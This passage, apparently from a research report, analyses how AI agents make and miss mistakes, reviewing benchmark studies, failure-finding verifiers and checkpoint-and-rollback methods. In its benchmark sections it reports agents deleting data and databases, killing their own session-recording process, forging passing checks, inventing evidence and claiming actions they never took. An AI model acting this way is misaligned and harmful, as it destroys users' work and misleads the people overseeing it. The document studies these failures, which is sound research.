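These accounts show that certain chains of events can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often these occur or which kind of error is most common.

A loud loss, such as a deleted database, is probably more likely to become public than a silent one, such as a wrong total. The deletion stops a website at a precise time and makes a good story. A wrong total may look like an ordinary bookkeeping mistake, and a company that traces it to an agent has little reason to publicize it. If half of all loud losses became public but only one in a hundred silent ones did, a collection of 95 loud cases and 5 silent ones would represent 190 loud losses and 500 silent ones. Nobody knows the real proportions, but even a moderate difference in reporting would make deletions look like a larger share of losses than they are. Incident collections inherit this bias. The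 AI Incident Database, for example, normally lists only incidents already reported elsewhere.

There is also no count of the tasks that went well. Cyera, which sells data-security software, collected 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million tasks, or about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion, and the collection supports neither figure. Benchmark runs are a better source of rates because researchers can examine successes as well as failures.

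Many accounts also depend on one person's report. In March 2026 a user complained that Claude Code repeatedly wiped uncommitted work, meaning changes not yet saved in the project's version history. The user later posted a correction, reproduced in a Hacker News thread, explaining that a tool they had built kept resetting the folder to match a remote copy. Before the correction, a commenter had investigated and found that Claude Code contained no code to run such a reset by itself, but guessed wrongly that the user had scheduled the agent to do it. The correction covers only this user's case, and another commenter described Claude making a mess of a project with a bulk replacement and then discarding the work with a hard reset.

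The story of the 48,000 files comes from a single Reddit post that its author has since deleted. TechRadar reported the post, and SC Media UK summarised TechRadar's article, so the two articles add little evidence beyond the post itself.

An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is also weak evidence. PocketOS's founder published the agent's statement that it had guessed instead of checking. In the discussion of Gupta's case, one reader argued that a model asked why it did something will only produce what a person might plausibly answer. Another replied that the model can at least reread the session record, which may be too long for the user to search. A model can help find the command that did the damage, but its reasons for choosing that command need to be checked against the record. Grigorev's report is the most useful of the three main accounts because it gives times, quotes the agent's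 proposal from before the deletion, and describes the author's own mistakes.

A brief search found no confirmed case of an agent's faulty migration that people discovered days or weeks later. This is very weak evidence that such errors are rare, given how they stay hidden and who would have to report them. The nearest confirmed example is Meiklejohn's two-day silent failure, but it followed changes to a program's code and involved no incorrect stored data.

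Explain Analyze's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* describes a closer match, though it may be an illustration and not a real event. A database table has the wrong grain, meaning each row stands for the wrong unit, and the mistake passes review because it doesn't look destructive. By the time of the repair, the decision is three months old and the table has gained 11 million rows. The post calls a deleted table "the lucky case" by comparison, because a deletion has a known time and people have practised restoring from backups. The table with the wrong grain has no good earlier state to restore. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, because restoring the database to its state before the import would remove ten days of real orders along with the wrong amounts. Unless the migration was done in stages that kept the old structure usable, somebody has to plan a second migration to correct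 the first.

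## How often the first mistake is noticed, and what a passing result hides

Benchmark runs can show how often agents overlook an early mistake, which accident reports can't. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs, both successes and failures. They recorded where each run first went wrong, whether the agent noticed and recovered, and whether it did any damage while reaching a passing result.

### The runs and their labels

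Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line, supplied 1,851 of the runs. Another 565 came from SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs in software projects, and 102 came from BixBench, in which they analyse biological data. Rahman and colleagues call the Terminal-Bench tasks "computer use", although the agents only type commands. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench agents ran on five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the BixBench agents used newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

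Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one. The runs fall into four groups, depending on whether they contained a mistake and whether they passed. Rahman and colleagues report the sizes of two groups, 343 and 588, and the other two can be calculated from their totals.

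| | First mistake marked | No mistake marked |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 804 |
| Task failed | 783 | 588 |

The 588 runs, 43% of failures, have no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues interpret them as failures that built up gradually. But no step in these runs has a "wrong" label, so the group could also include runs that hit a step limit, runs that broke a requirement the agent had no way of knowing, and mistakes the annotators missed.

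### A rule that should rule out recovery

Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if the agent commits to something wrong on the evidence available at that point and the step sends the task "away from any path that could still solve it".

Rahman and colleagues evidently mean the last condition loosely, since they add that a run can succeed if a later step offsets the error. On that reading, a mistake sends the work in the wrong direction, but a later step can correct it. Taken literally, the condition would rule out recovery because it leaves the agent no path to a solution, yet 343 runs with a marked mistake solved the task.

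The looser rule fits the counts but is harder to apply, because almost any detour leads away from the solution for a while. A programmer may try a fix, see a test fail and replace the fix, which is normal. Many of the step labels came from an earlier paper, *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators labelled such reverted attempts in successful runs as "trial-and-error" steps. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardized the labels, but if some of these attempts still count as mistakes, ordinary experimenting will look like recovery. The effect would be largest in software, where 44% of the successful runs contain a marked mistake.

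The condition about evidence is also hard to meet with these labels. For failed runs, the annotators in Li and colleagues' project started from the failing test and worked backwards to the earliest decision that led to it. Someone who knows how a run ended may find it hard to judge a step only by what the agent knew at the time. The shop's agent would be at fault with or without hindsight, because it could see the mug listed at 1250 at step 12.

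### Noticing and recovering

After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs (783 of 1,126). In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its reasoning that anything had gone wrong, and in 72.6% it carried on with new actions or declared the task done. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Language models judged whether agents noticed the mistake and whether they carried on. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and detection as directional.

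They call the combination of not recovering, not noticing and carrying on a "failure signature". Of the runs with a mistake, 13.7% showed all three, compared with about 19% expected if the three were unrelated. The rate is lower because the agents that tend to overlook their mistakes also tend to recover.

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, while command-line agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. An agent fixing a bug can run the project's tests, try another fix if one fails, and confirm the repair when they pass, without ever working out which earlier step was the mistake. At a command line, an agent can learn from an error message that a command failed, but often not which earlier decision was responsible or whether its next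 attempt has brought the task closer to completion.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from other differences. Command-line runs with a mistake contained 7.5 wrong steps on average, compared with 2.8 in software, so the command-line tasks may have been harder for these models. Some of the software recoveries could also be due to how trial and error was labelled. A cleaner test would give agents the same tasks with and without a test suite.

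Agents that are stuck don't seem to recover when given more steps. Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of steps on a mixture of coding and command-line tasks. GPT-5 solved 47% of the tasks with a limit of 40 steps and no more with a limit of 150. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 38% to 42%, and all of that gain came by step 100.

Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either kind of work. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether they noticed or not. (This is above the overall 72%, perhaps because the comparison leaves some runs out.) Command-line agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Noticing appears harmful in the combined data, where a rough calculation from the published percentages gives a recovery rate of about a quarter for agents that noticed and nearly half for those that didn't. This is only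 because most of the noticing happened in command-line runs, which seldom recovered either way.

Even so, agents do correct many of their errors. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. Agents later repaired 62% of these, not counting the one error in each run that decided the outcome. Another 31% lasted until the end, and 7% were never repaired but did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the count. Rahman and colleagues' rule excludes many such slips because they don't lead away from a solution, so the low recovery rate they report applies to a smaller and more serious group of errors.

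### Short streaks and lasting damage

Wrong steps tend to follow one another. In software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread, with one wrong step making the next 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

The same figures imply that streaks of wrong steps are short. If each wrong step in a software run has a 40.4% chance of being followed by another, the average streak lasts 1/(1 − 0.404) steps, or about 1.7. For command-line runs the average is 2.4. Only 7% of software streaks and 20% of command-line streaks would last more than three steps. After a streak, an agent would take an average of 19 correct steps at the command line before going wrong again, and 33 in software, where a whole run is only about 30 steps long.

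Yet four in five command-line runs with a mistake end in failure. An unbroken series of bad decisions can't usually be the reason, so the damaged state, such as a missing file or a false belief, must often persist through sound steps. In the shop's run, step 12 would be labeled wrong and the installation work after it sound, and the next wrong label might not come until the import at step 90. A statistic based only on consecutive steps would miss the connection between the two mistakes.

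*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every later step that depends on an error as wrong too, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Under this rule, between 32% and 65% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, depending on the type of task. In runs that contain a mistake, Rahman and colleagues mark roughly 10% of the steps as wrong for software tasks and 22% for command-line tasks. The tasks and models also differ, but the choice of rule probably explains much of the gap.

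Differences between runs could produce the clustering even if errors don't spread, just as they can make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose that no step affects any other, and that 5% of software runs get 62% of their steps wrong while the other 95% get 1.8% wrong. The step after a correct one would then be wrong 3.0% of the time, and the step after a wrong one 40.6% of the time, almost exactly as observed. About 45% of 30-step runs would contain a mistake, compared with 46% of the real software runs. To separate the two explanations, researchers could shuffle the steps within each run and see how much of the clustering remains.

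Better evidence of inherited errors comes from a language model that read each run and classified every mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 39% in the last third. Weighting the published figures by the number of mistakes of each type gives an inherited share of about 55% overall. A second model's classifications agreed only moderately with the first model's (kappa 0.64).

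Later mistakes were also more often faulty actions, such as invalid commands, which made up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. The share of faults in reasoning and planning fell from 46% of first mistakes to 35% of all mistakes. Many of the errors easiest to see in a log therefore result from a wrong belief formed earlier.

### Endings that look correct

Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and command-line runs ended on a step labelled correct (the caption to their chart gives 83.5%). They call these failures silent because the final step shows no sign of what went wrong.

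The percentage is less striking because roughly 81% of all steps in runs with a mistake were correct, so the last step was about as likely to be correct as any other. It is also unclear which runs the percentage covers. The separate figures for software (70.7%) and command-line work (87.6%) combine to 83.5% if they cover all 1,088 software and command-line runs with a marked mistake, and the agent solved the task in nearly a third of those runs. Even so, a reviewer who reads only the end of a run will usually miss the step where it went wrong.

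### Damage in runs that pass

A passing result can also hide harm that has nothing to do with the task. In a separate safety audit of every run, a language model identified 65 unsafe actions, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and about 49 (75%) were irreversible. Agents acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases.

Some of these runs counted as solved, including the one in which an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment. In another, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session. Depending on which of two models judged the actions, 3 or 14 of the 1,147 solved runs (0.3% or 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action. The details of the 65 actions seem fairly consistent between judges, but the estimated frequency is not.

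The labels for ordinary mistakes mark 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, since deleting a folder, for example, can be a good way to make a build succeed. A simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of them.

The rate is hard to apply to real work because the benchmark environments were disposable. An agent may take more risks in a container that looks temporary than on a company's server, but a live system has more for the agent to destroy.

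Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test to catch them. Rahman and colleagues don't say how many runs this happened in. Li and colleagues also found that agents often invented evidence or presented placeholder output as real results in the 65 task categories, out of 340, that none of their five models could solve. The two observations aren't independent, because many of Rahman and colleagues' runs come from the same collection.

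Violations are much more common if the standard includes following the rules and telling the customer the truth. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested agents as customer-service representatives for an airline and an online shop, using τ-bench, a benchmark that mainly checks whether the agent reached the right result. With GPT-5 as a judge, they found that 27–78% of the successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy, misstating it to the customer or claiming an action that the agent never took. Agents completed between 2% and 24% of tasks without a violation in all four attempts.

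GPT-5 was also one of the three models under test, so it was partly judging its own work. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and also found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of its 58 perfect-scoring runs. But a procedural violation can be as minor as skipping a required confirmation, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 0.3–1.2% for irreversible damage.

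The shop's migration would count as neither destructive nor dishonest, because the agent harmed nothing outside its task and any error in its report was unintentional. A benchmark would pass the run unless its tests checked the amounts.

### Can a model find the first mistake?

People can't read every run, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether models could do it for them. They selected 1,423 runs for a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The table gives the results for runs that contained a mistake.

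| Model | Software: exact step | Software: within three steps | Command line: exact step | Command line: within three steps | Science: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
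| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

The models did far better than random guessing, which would find the exact step in only a few percent of software runs. The science runs were easier because half of those with a mistake had fewer than ten steps, but there were only 38 of them.

The software results may make the models look worse than they are. The models' instructions defined an error as a step that, among other things, contributes to a wrong outcome or prevents a correct solution. No step does either in a run that solves its task, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would report no error there. Most of the 306 software runs that TRAVERSE classes as failed had probably succeeded, because 72% of software runs with a marked mistake solved the task. Claude Opus 4.6 reported an error in only 31.7%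 of those 306 runs, but in 92.2% of the command-line runs with a mistake, most of which had failed. The published results don't show how much of the gap comes from the wording. The benchmark's make-up is also unclear, since it contains 600 software runs and the collection behind it has only 565.

Rahman and colleagues say it is much easier to tell whether a run contains a mistake than to find the mistake. They measure detection with F1, a score that combines the share of flawed runs a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best score was 69.9% for software runs and 88.2% for command-line runs. But flagging every run as flawed would score 67.5% and 85.7%, because flawed runs make up 51% and 75% of the two sets. Five of the six models scored below 67.5% on software. The best score was well above the score for flagging every run only on the science runs, where it was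 80.0% compared with 54.3%.

Models also struggle to find errors in other tests, especially in long runs. *TRAJDEBUG* tested seven models on finding the deciding error in 86 failed coding runs that averaged 120 steps. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, each found it in 17.4% of the runs. The paper's own method, which tracks whether each error was later repaired, found it in 24.4%.

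Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 shorter runs, which averaged between 3 and 16 agent steps depending on the type of task and outcome. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning did best, correctly identifying the first error, or recognizing that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. This score is not comparable with those for TRAVERSE, which don't give credit for recognizing error-free runs. On the longest quarter of runs, the models' scores fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, while their accuracy in labelling individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points. It seems easier to see that a late step is wrong than to trace the problem to its source.

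Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which did best on TRAVERSE, now have successors, but tests of somewhat newer models show no clear improvement. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to find the deciding error in 184 failed runs from Who&When, an older benchmark. Asked directly, the models named the exact step in 15–18% of runs. With DeFA, a method that maps which earlier results each step used, they reached 49–53%.

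The low scores for direct questions may partly reflect how the steps were numbered. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rises from 14.7% to 46.2% if answers one step away also count. In the *TRAJDEBUG* tests, it found the exact step in about 35% of runs from the same benchmark.

Errors that researchers insert are much easier to find. When asked directly, the three models Deng and colleagues tested found 68–72% of the inserted errors in a newer version of the benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show why such scores can mislead. In two of the systems they examined, a simple word-counting program found 95–100% of the inserted errors by reading each step's reasoning in isolation. A reviewer would have to compare the step with earlier ones to catch the shop's mistake, which this program could not do. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model they tested, found 57% of the errors in one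 of these systems, slightly fewer than the much older GPT-4.1. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Scout, a small trained verifier

Rahman and colleagues also trained a model, Scout, for the job. It has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and was trained on 1,904 labelled software and command-line runs. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given the correct labels and wrote an explanation for each run, and the researchers first trained Scout to imitate those explanations. Scout then generated its own labels and received a reward when they matched the human ones.

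Because wrong steps are rare, Scout's reward multiplies the share of correct steps it recognizes by the share of wrong steps it recognizes. In a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones, a model that labels every step correct recognizes 100% of the correct steps and none of the wrong ones. Averaging those shares would give it 50%, but multiplying them gives it no reward for the steps. A model that recognizes two thirds of each group gets 0.44. A smaller part of the reward is for correctly judging whether the run contains any mistake.

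Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than much larger general models, including in scientific work, which it was not trained on. They also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, this gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3% when they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose. On BixBench, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

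The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight tasks, and most of Scout's training runs came from an earlier collection of Terminal-Bench work. Rahman and colleagues kept the test of finding mistakes separate from the training data, but they don't say whether they did the same for the tasks in this comparison. The gains on SWE-bench were smaller. Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 77.4% when Gemini 3 Flash chose and 76.8% for single attempts by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the three agents there.

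A verifier trained on a benchmark's labels may also learn patterns that don't carry over to other runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models to find inserted errors in runs where the recorded reasoning happened to stop at the error. Both scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models' accuracy fell by at most 9. Scout can't have relied on this clue, because its training runs contain agents' own mistakes. Its reported success in science also suggests that it learned something more general, but Xu and Gao did not test Scout.

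Choosing among finished runs helps only if at least one is right. If the shop had run its migration five times on copies of the database, and the agent had read the amounts as dollars each time, Scout would have had five wrong databases to choose from. A verifier that flagged step 12 during the run could have prevented the import, though when to check is a separate question.

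## Checkpoints: how often to save and how far back to go

Suppose the shop's agent prints a sample invoice at step 110, sees the mug at $1,250.00 and realises that the old database used cents. It can repair the existing work or, if it has a checkpoint (a saved state) from before the mistake, go back to that. Restoring a checkpoint and discarding what came after it is called a rollback.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

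An agent's checkpoint has to include its environment, its context, and its position in the task, meaning which parts are finished and which commands are still running. The position is often part of the context, but some harnesses keep it in a separate to-do list. All three have to come from the same moment.

If the shop restores only the database, to its empty state before the import, the agent's context still contains the success message from step 90. The agent keeps testing imported data that no longer exists. If it notices the empty table, it runs the import again, with the line about dollars still in its plan.

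If the shop restores only the agent's context to step 11, the agent has no record of the import, but the new database already holds 30,000 orders. A second import either fails on duplicate order numbers or leaves the database with 60,000 orders. The agent may also mistake the wrong amounts for correct ones.

If both go back but a separate to-do list doesn't, the list still marks the import as done and the agent skips it. Such false marks ruined every episode in the booking experiments described earlier.

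### How often to save

Long before AI agents, people who ran week-long calculations on large computers had to decide how often to save. Saving more often takes time away from the calculation but reduces the work that has to be repeated after a crash. J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval between saves in 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation.

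Let C be the time one save takes, M the average time between crashes, and T the interval between saves. Saving takes a fraction C/T of the time. A crash comes on average halfway through an interval and loses T/2 of work, so with one crash per M, repeating lost work takes a fraction T/(2M) of the time. The total, C/T + T/(2M), is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives T = √(2CM).

If a save takes 1 minute and a crash happens every 200 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 200), or 20 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take 5% of the time. The exact choice matters little, since an interval of 10 or 40 minutes raises their combined share only from 10% to 12.5%. Reloading a checkpoint takes time too, but about the same amount for any interval.

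### When the checkpoint already holds the error

A crash stops the work at once, so every checkpoint was saved before it happened. After a silent error, the work continues and the next checkpoint contains the error.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem for supercomputers, where stored data can change without warning. It first assumes that the machine keeps every checkpoint and that someone can tell when the error occurred. The best interval is then still about √(2CM), however long errors stay hidden. A longer delay in detection increases the time lost to each error, but by the same amount for every interval, so it is no reason to save more or less often. An earlier formula added the average delay to M. For a delay of one day, that would have lengthened the interval in the example from 20 minutes to 57.

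Saxena and colleagues recommend a checkpoint interval slightly longer than the delay between an error and its detection, but their formula includes no extra loss when the delay is shorter than the interval. Even when the delay is short, a checkpoint can be saved after the error and before its detection, which spoils that checkpoint. This is why they also advise keeping more than one.

Keeping many checkpoints is of little use if nobody knows which ones are free of errors. In *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017) consider this a bigger problem than the storage the checkpoints need. They propose checking the work before each save and keeping the new checkpoint only if the check passes.

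Let V be the time a check takes, and suppose for now that the check finds every error. After W minutes of work, the check and the save take another V + C minutes. The chance of an error during the interval is about W/M. Because the check comes only at the end, an error means repeating all W minutes, instead of half of them on average. The overhead per minute of work is therefore about (V + C)/W + W/M, which is smallest when W = √((V + C)M).

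With a 4-minute check and the earlier figures, the best interval is √(5 × 200), or about 32 minutes. The overhead is about 32%, compared with 10% for crashes. Most of the increase comes from the time spent checking. If checks took no time, the best interval would be 14 minutes and the overhead 14%.

When checks are quick, checking more often than saving can reduce overhead. Three evenly spaced checks per save reduce average repeated work to two thirds of the interval between saves, because the earlier checks catch some errors before the interval ends. At 4 minutes per check, however, the extra checks would raise the overhead in the example to about 42%.

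When checks take a lot of time or compute, it can be better to check before only some of the saves. After a failed check, someone has to test the unchecked checkpoints to find the last sound one. Aupy and colleagues point out that a binary search makes this faster. It tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from sound to faulty, and so on. For 200 checkpoints, this takes about eight tests.

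The shop's owner could easily find that the wrong amounts first appeared at step 90 by checking the price of the mug in saved copies of the new database. But the agent's context at step 89 already contains the line about dollars, so an agent restored to that point would import the same wrong amounts again. Searching for the first damaged file or table can therefore lead to a checkpoint saved after the original mistake.

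### How many checkpoints to keep

Storage is limited, so most systems delete old checkpoints. Suppose a system saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes and keeps the latest ten, and an error occurs just after a save. The checkpoint from that save is sound, but the system deletes it after ten more saves, or 200 minutes. If the error is still hidden by then, all ten remaining checkpoints contain it.

Suppose also that a hidden error has the same chance of being discovered in each minute it remains hidden, so the delay follows an exponential distribution. If the mean delay is d minutes, the chance that the error stays hidden for at least 200 minutes is e^(−200/d), which is about 4% for a mean delay of one hour and 87% for one day. For an error that occurs just before a save, the limit is 180 minutes, and the chances rise to 5% and 88%.

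To reduce the risk to 5% when the mean delay is one day, the system would have to keep three days of checkpoints, or 216. Aupy and colleagues suggest studying systems that keep some older checkpoints instead of only the latest ones. Ten checkpoints whose ages roughly double, from 20 minutes to 40, 80 and so on, would reach back about a week. But the nearest sound checkpoint might be almost twice as old as the error, so the system would have more work to repeat.

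Making each save faster can increase the risk of losing every sound checkpoint, because the best interval between saves gets shorter and the same number of checkpoints covers less time. Aupy and colleagues calculated this risk for ten days of work on a machine that keeps three checkpoints, has an error about every nine hours, and detects errors after a mean delay of 17.5 minutes. When a save took ten minutes, the best interval was about 100 minutes and the risk was 1 in 2,617. When a save took one minute, the best interval was under 35 minutes and the risk was 1 in 2.

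### Where the formulas fail for agents

The formulas assume that errors occur at random and at a steady rate. But an agent's risk is concentrated in a few decisions, such as how to interpret a column, so saving before those decisions and before commands that are hard to reverse makes more sense than saving at regular intervals.

They also assume that repeating the work usually fixes it. That is reasonable when a stored bit has flipped by chance, but an agent that reads the same rows again may well draw the same conclusion. If the chance of repeating the mistake is 5%, the work takes 1.05 attempts on average, and at 80% it takes five. If the agent always repeats the mistake, going back never helps.

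Perfect checks are rare even for supercomputers, so *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) studies checks that can miss a recent error but always find it within a known number of steps. Suppose the limit is ten steps, counting the step with the error, and the system checks and saves every nine steps. A clean check at step 18 shows that the checkpoint from step 9 is sound, but the checkpoint from step 18 might still contain a recent error. If the check at step 18 fails, the system has to return to the start, because the error could have occurred before step 9. Two checkpoints are enough for this scheme.

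No such limit exists for the shop's mistake, because the agent's checks would have passed at any later step. Even keeping twenty checkpoints would not guarantee that one of them predates the mistake.

Many agents can save quickly because their files are small. If a save takes one second and serious mistakes come every 200 minutes, Young's formula gives an interval of about two and a half minutes, so a harness might as well save at every step. It is harder to decide how long to keep the checkpoints and which one to restore.

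### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and working folder at every call to the model. The agent can ask for a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and context from that point and adds the note, and the agent continues from there. The system takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running the commands again, so returning to step 10 doesn't resend an email from step 5.

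They tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order, which the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program describes the first requirement the work doesn't meet. The run ends when the work meets every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail the same requirement. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

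| Strategy | What it does | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on from the current state after a failed submission | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with experiences | Starts again from the beginning with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | Continues, but a second model can block any action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | Can return to any listed checkpoint with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% |

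With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over restarting could be due to chance. The safety reviewer, a small model, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, perhaps because it also blocked necessary commands.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair an astronomy program and produce a catalogue of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. With Continue, it repaired the program but ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals, and the run met nine of ten requirements. Restarting restored the files but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 new attempts got everything right. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

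Zhuang and colleagues also divided the tasks into thirds by run length under Continue. AgentRewind's lead over the best alternative was modest for the shortest third and much larger for the other two. Going back may well matter more in longer runs, but agents that get stuck also produce long runs, so the longer groups probably contain more tasks on which Continue failed. The runs were also fairly short, with GPT-5.4 averaging about 50 model and tool calls under Continue, or roughly 25 steps.

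MettleBench probably favors rollback, because many of its tasks involve commands whose effects the tools can't reverse. Every task can be solved without rollback, but an agent that makes a mistake may be unable to repair it. The gain from rollback was much smaller on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the success rate was 83.1% with AgentRewind and 78.7% with Continue, a difference of four tasks. The success rate with restarting was 70.8%.

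Rollback recovered only a minority of runs that were already stuck. Starting from 50 failed endpoints, AgentRewind completed the task in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for Continue.

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| What happens when the agent goes back | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Files and context return, and the agent gets its note | 87.8% |
| Only the files return, and the agent gets its note | 65.9% |
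| Files and context return, without a note | 51.2% |
| Only the context returns, and the agent gets its note | 43.9% |
| No rollback (Continue) | 62.2% |

Restoring only the context was much worse than never going back, because the restored text described files that had since changed. Restoring everything without a note was also worse than never going back. The tests used the least random setting, at which a model given the same text tends to write the same answer. Agents without a note may therefore have repeated their mistakes, and a more random setting might have made the note less important.

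Besides the agent's context, AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs that run elsewhere. Even within the folder, it doesn't restore the version history of a top-level Git repository, empty directories or most file permissions. If a shop's order database runs on a server outside the folder, as it usually does, AgentRewind would restore the agent's context but leave the imported orders in place, which is the combination that did worst in the tests.

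The system also depends on outside checks to detect that a run has gone wrong. In MettleBench, a program reported the errors to the agent after every failed submission. The shop's agent saw all its own tests pass, so it would have had no reason to return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Going back with the lesson learned

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (September 2026), Yu, Yao and colleagues focus more on what the agent should remember after a rollback. If an agent takes a key from a drawer and then returns to a point before it opened the drawer, it should remember where the key is but not assume that it is still holding it. Their system therefore keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of past attempts and an analysis of the latest failure, but leaves out descriptions of the current state.

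It also uses a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, to help decide when to go back. The reviewer examines the run when the agent asks for help and, by default, every four to eight steps. The more worrying the run looks, the sooner the next review happens. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the model first picks the part of the run that probably caused the problem, then the latest checkpoint in that part that avoids it.

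For the shop, the latest checkpoint without the false belief is just before step 12, but returning there means repeating all the installation work from steps 13 to 89. Returning to step 89 and adding a note that amounts are in cents would save that work. But the false line would still be in the plan beside the note and could influence the agent.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on household chores, simulated science experiments and research questions. With DeepSeek-V3, the average success rate across the three benchmarks was 62.9% for a plain agent and 69.4% with the system. With the newer Qwen3.8-27B, it was 71.9% for a plain agent, 73.5% for the best existing method and 76.5% with the system, though the existing method did slightly better on the research questions.

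On the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, a plain agent succeeded 67.9% of the time. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, retained lessons alone to 70.5%, and the two together to 76.8%. In both studies, rollback worked much better when the agent kept what it had learned, although in this one rollback alone did no harm.

Scheduled reviews might catch errors that an agent overlooks, but the evidence for this is weak. Success was 73.4% when only the agent could ask for a review, and 72.3% or 74.5% with only scheduled reviews, depending on the type of schedule. Combining agent requests with a fixed schedule gave 69.0%, lower than either alone, so differences of a few points may be partly noise. Yu and colleagues did not compare their system with AgentRewind directly.

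Both systems need a person or program to detect that something is wrong. Yu and colleagues' reviewer checks the run's history and signs such as repeated actions, returns to an earlier state and steps with no effect. The shop's run showed none of these signs. The reviewer might still have flagged the $1,250 mug, but it is the same model that had already accepted the mug.

### Checkpoints in current coding agents

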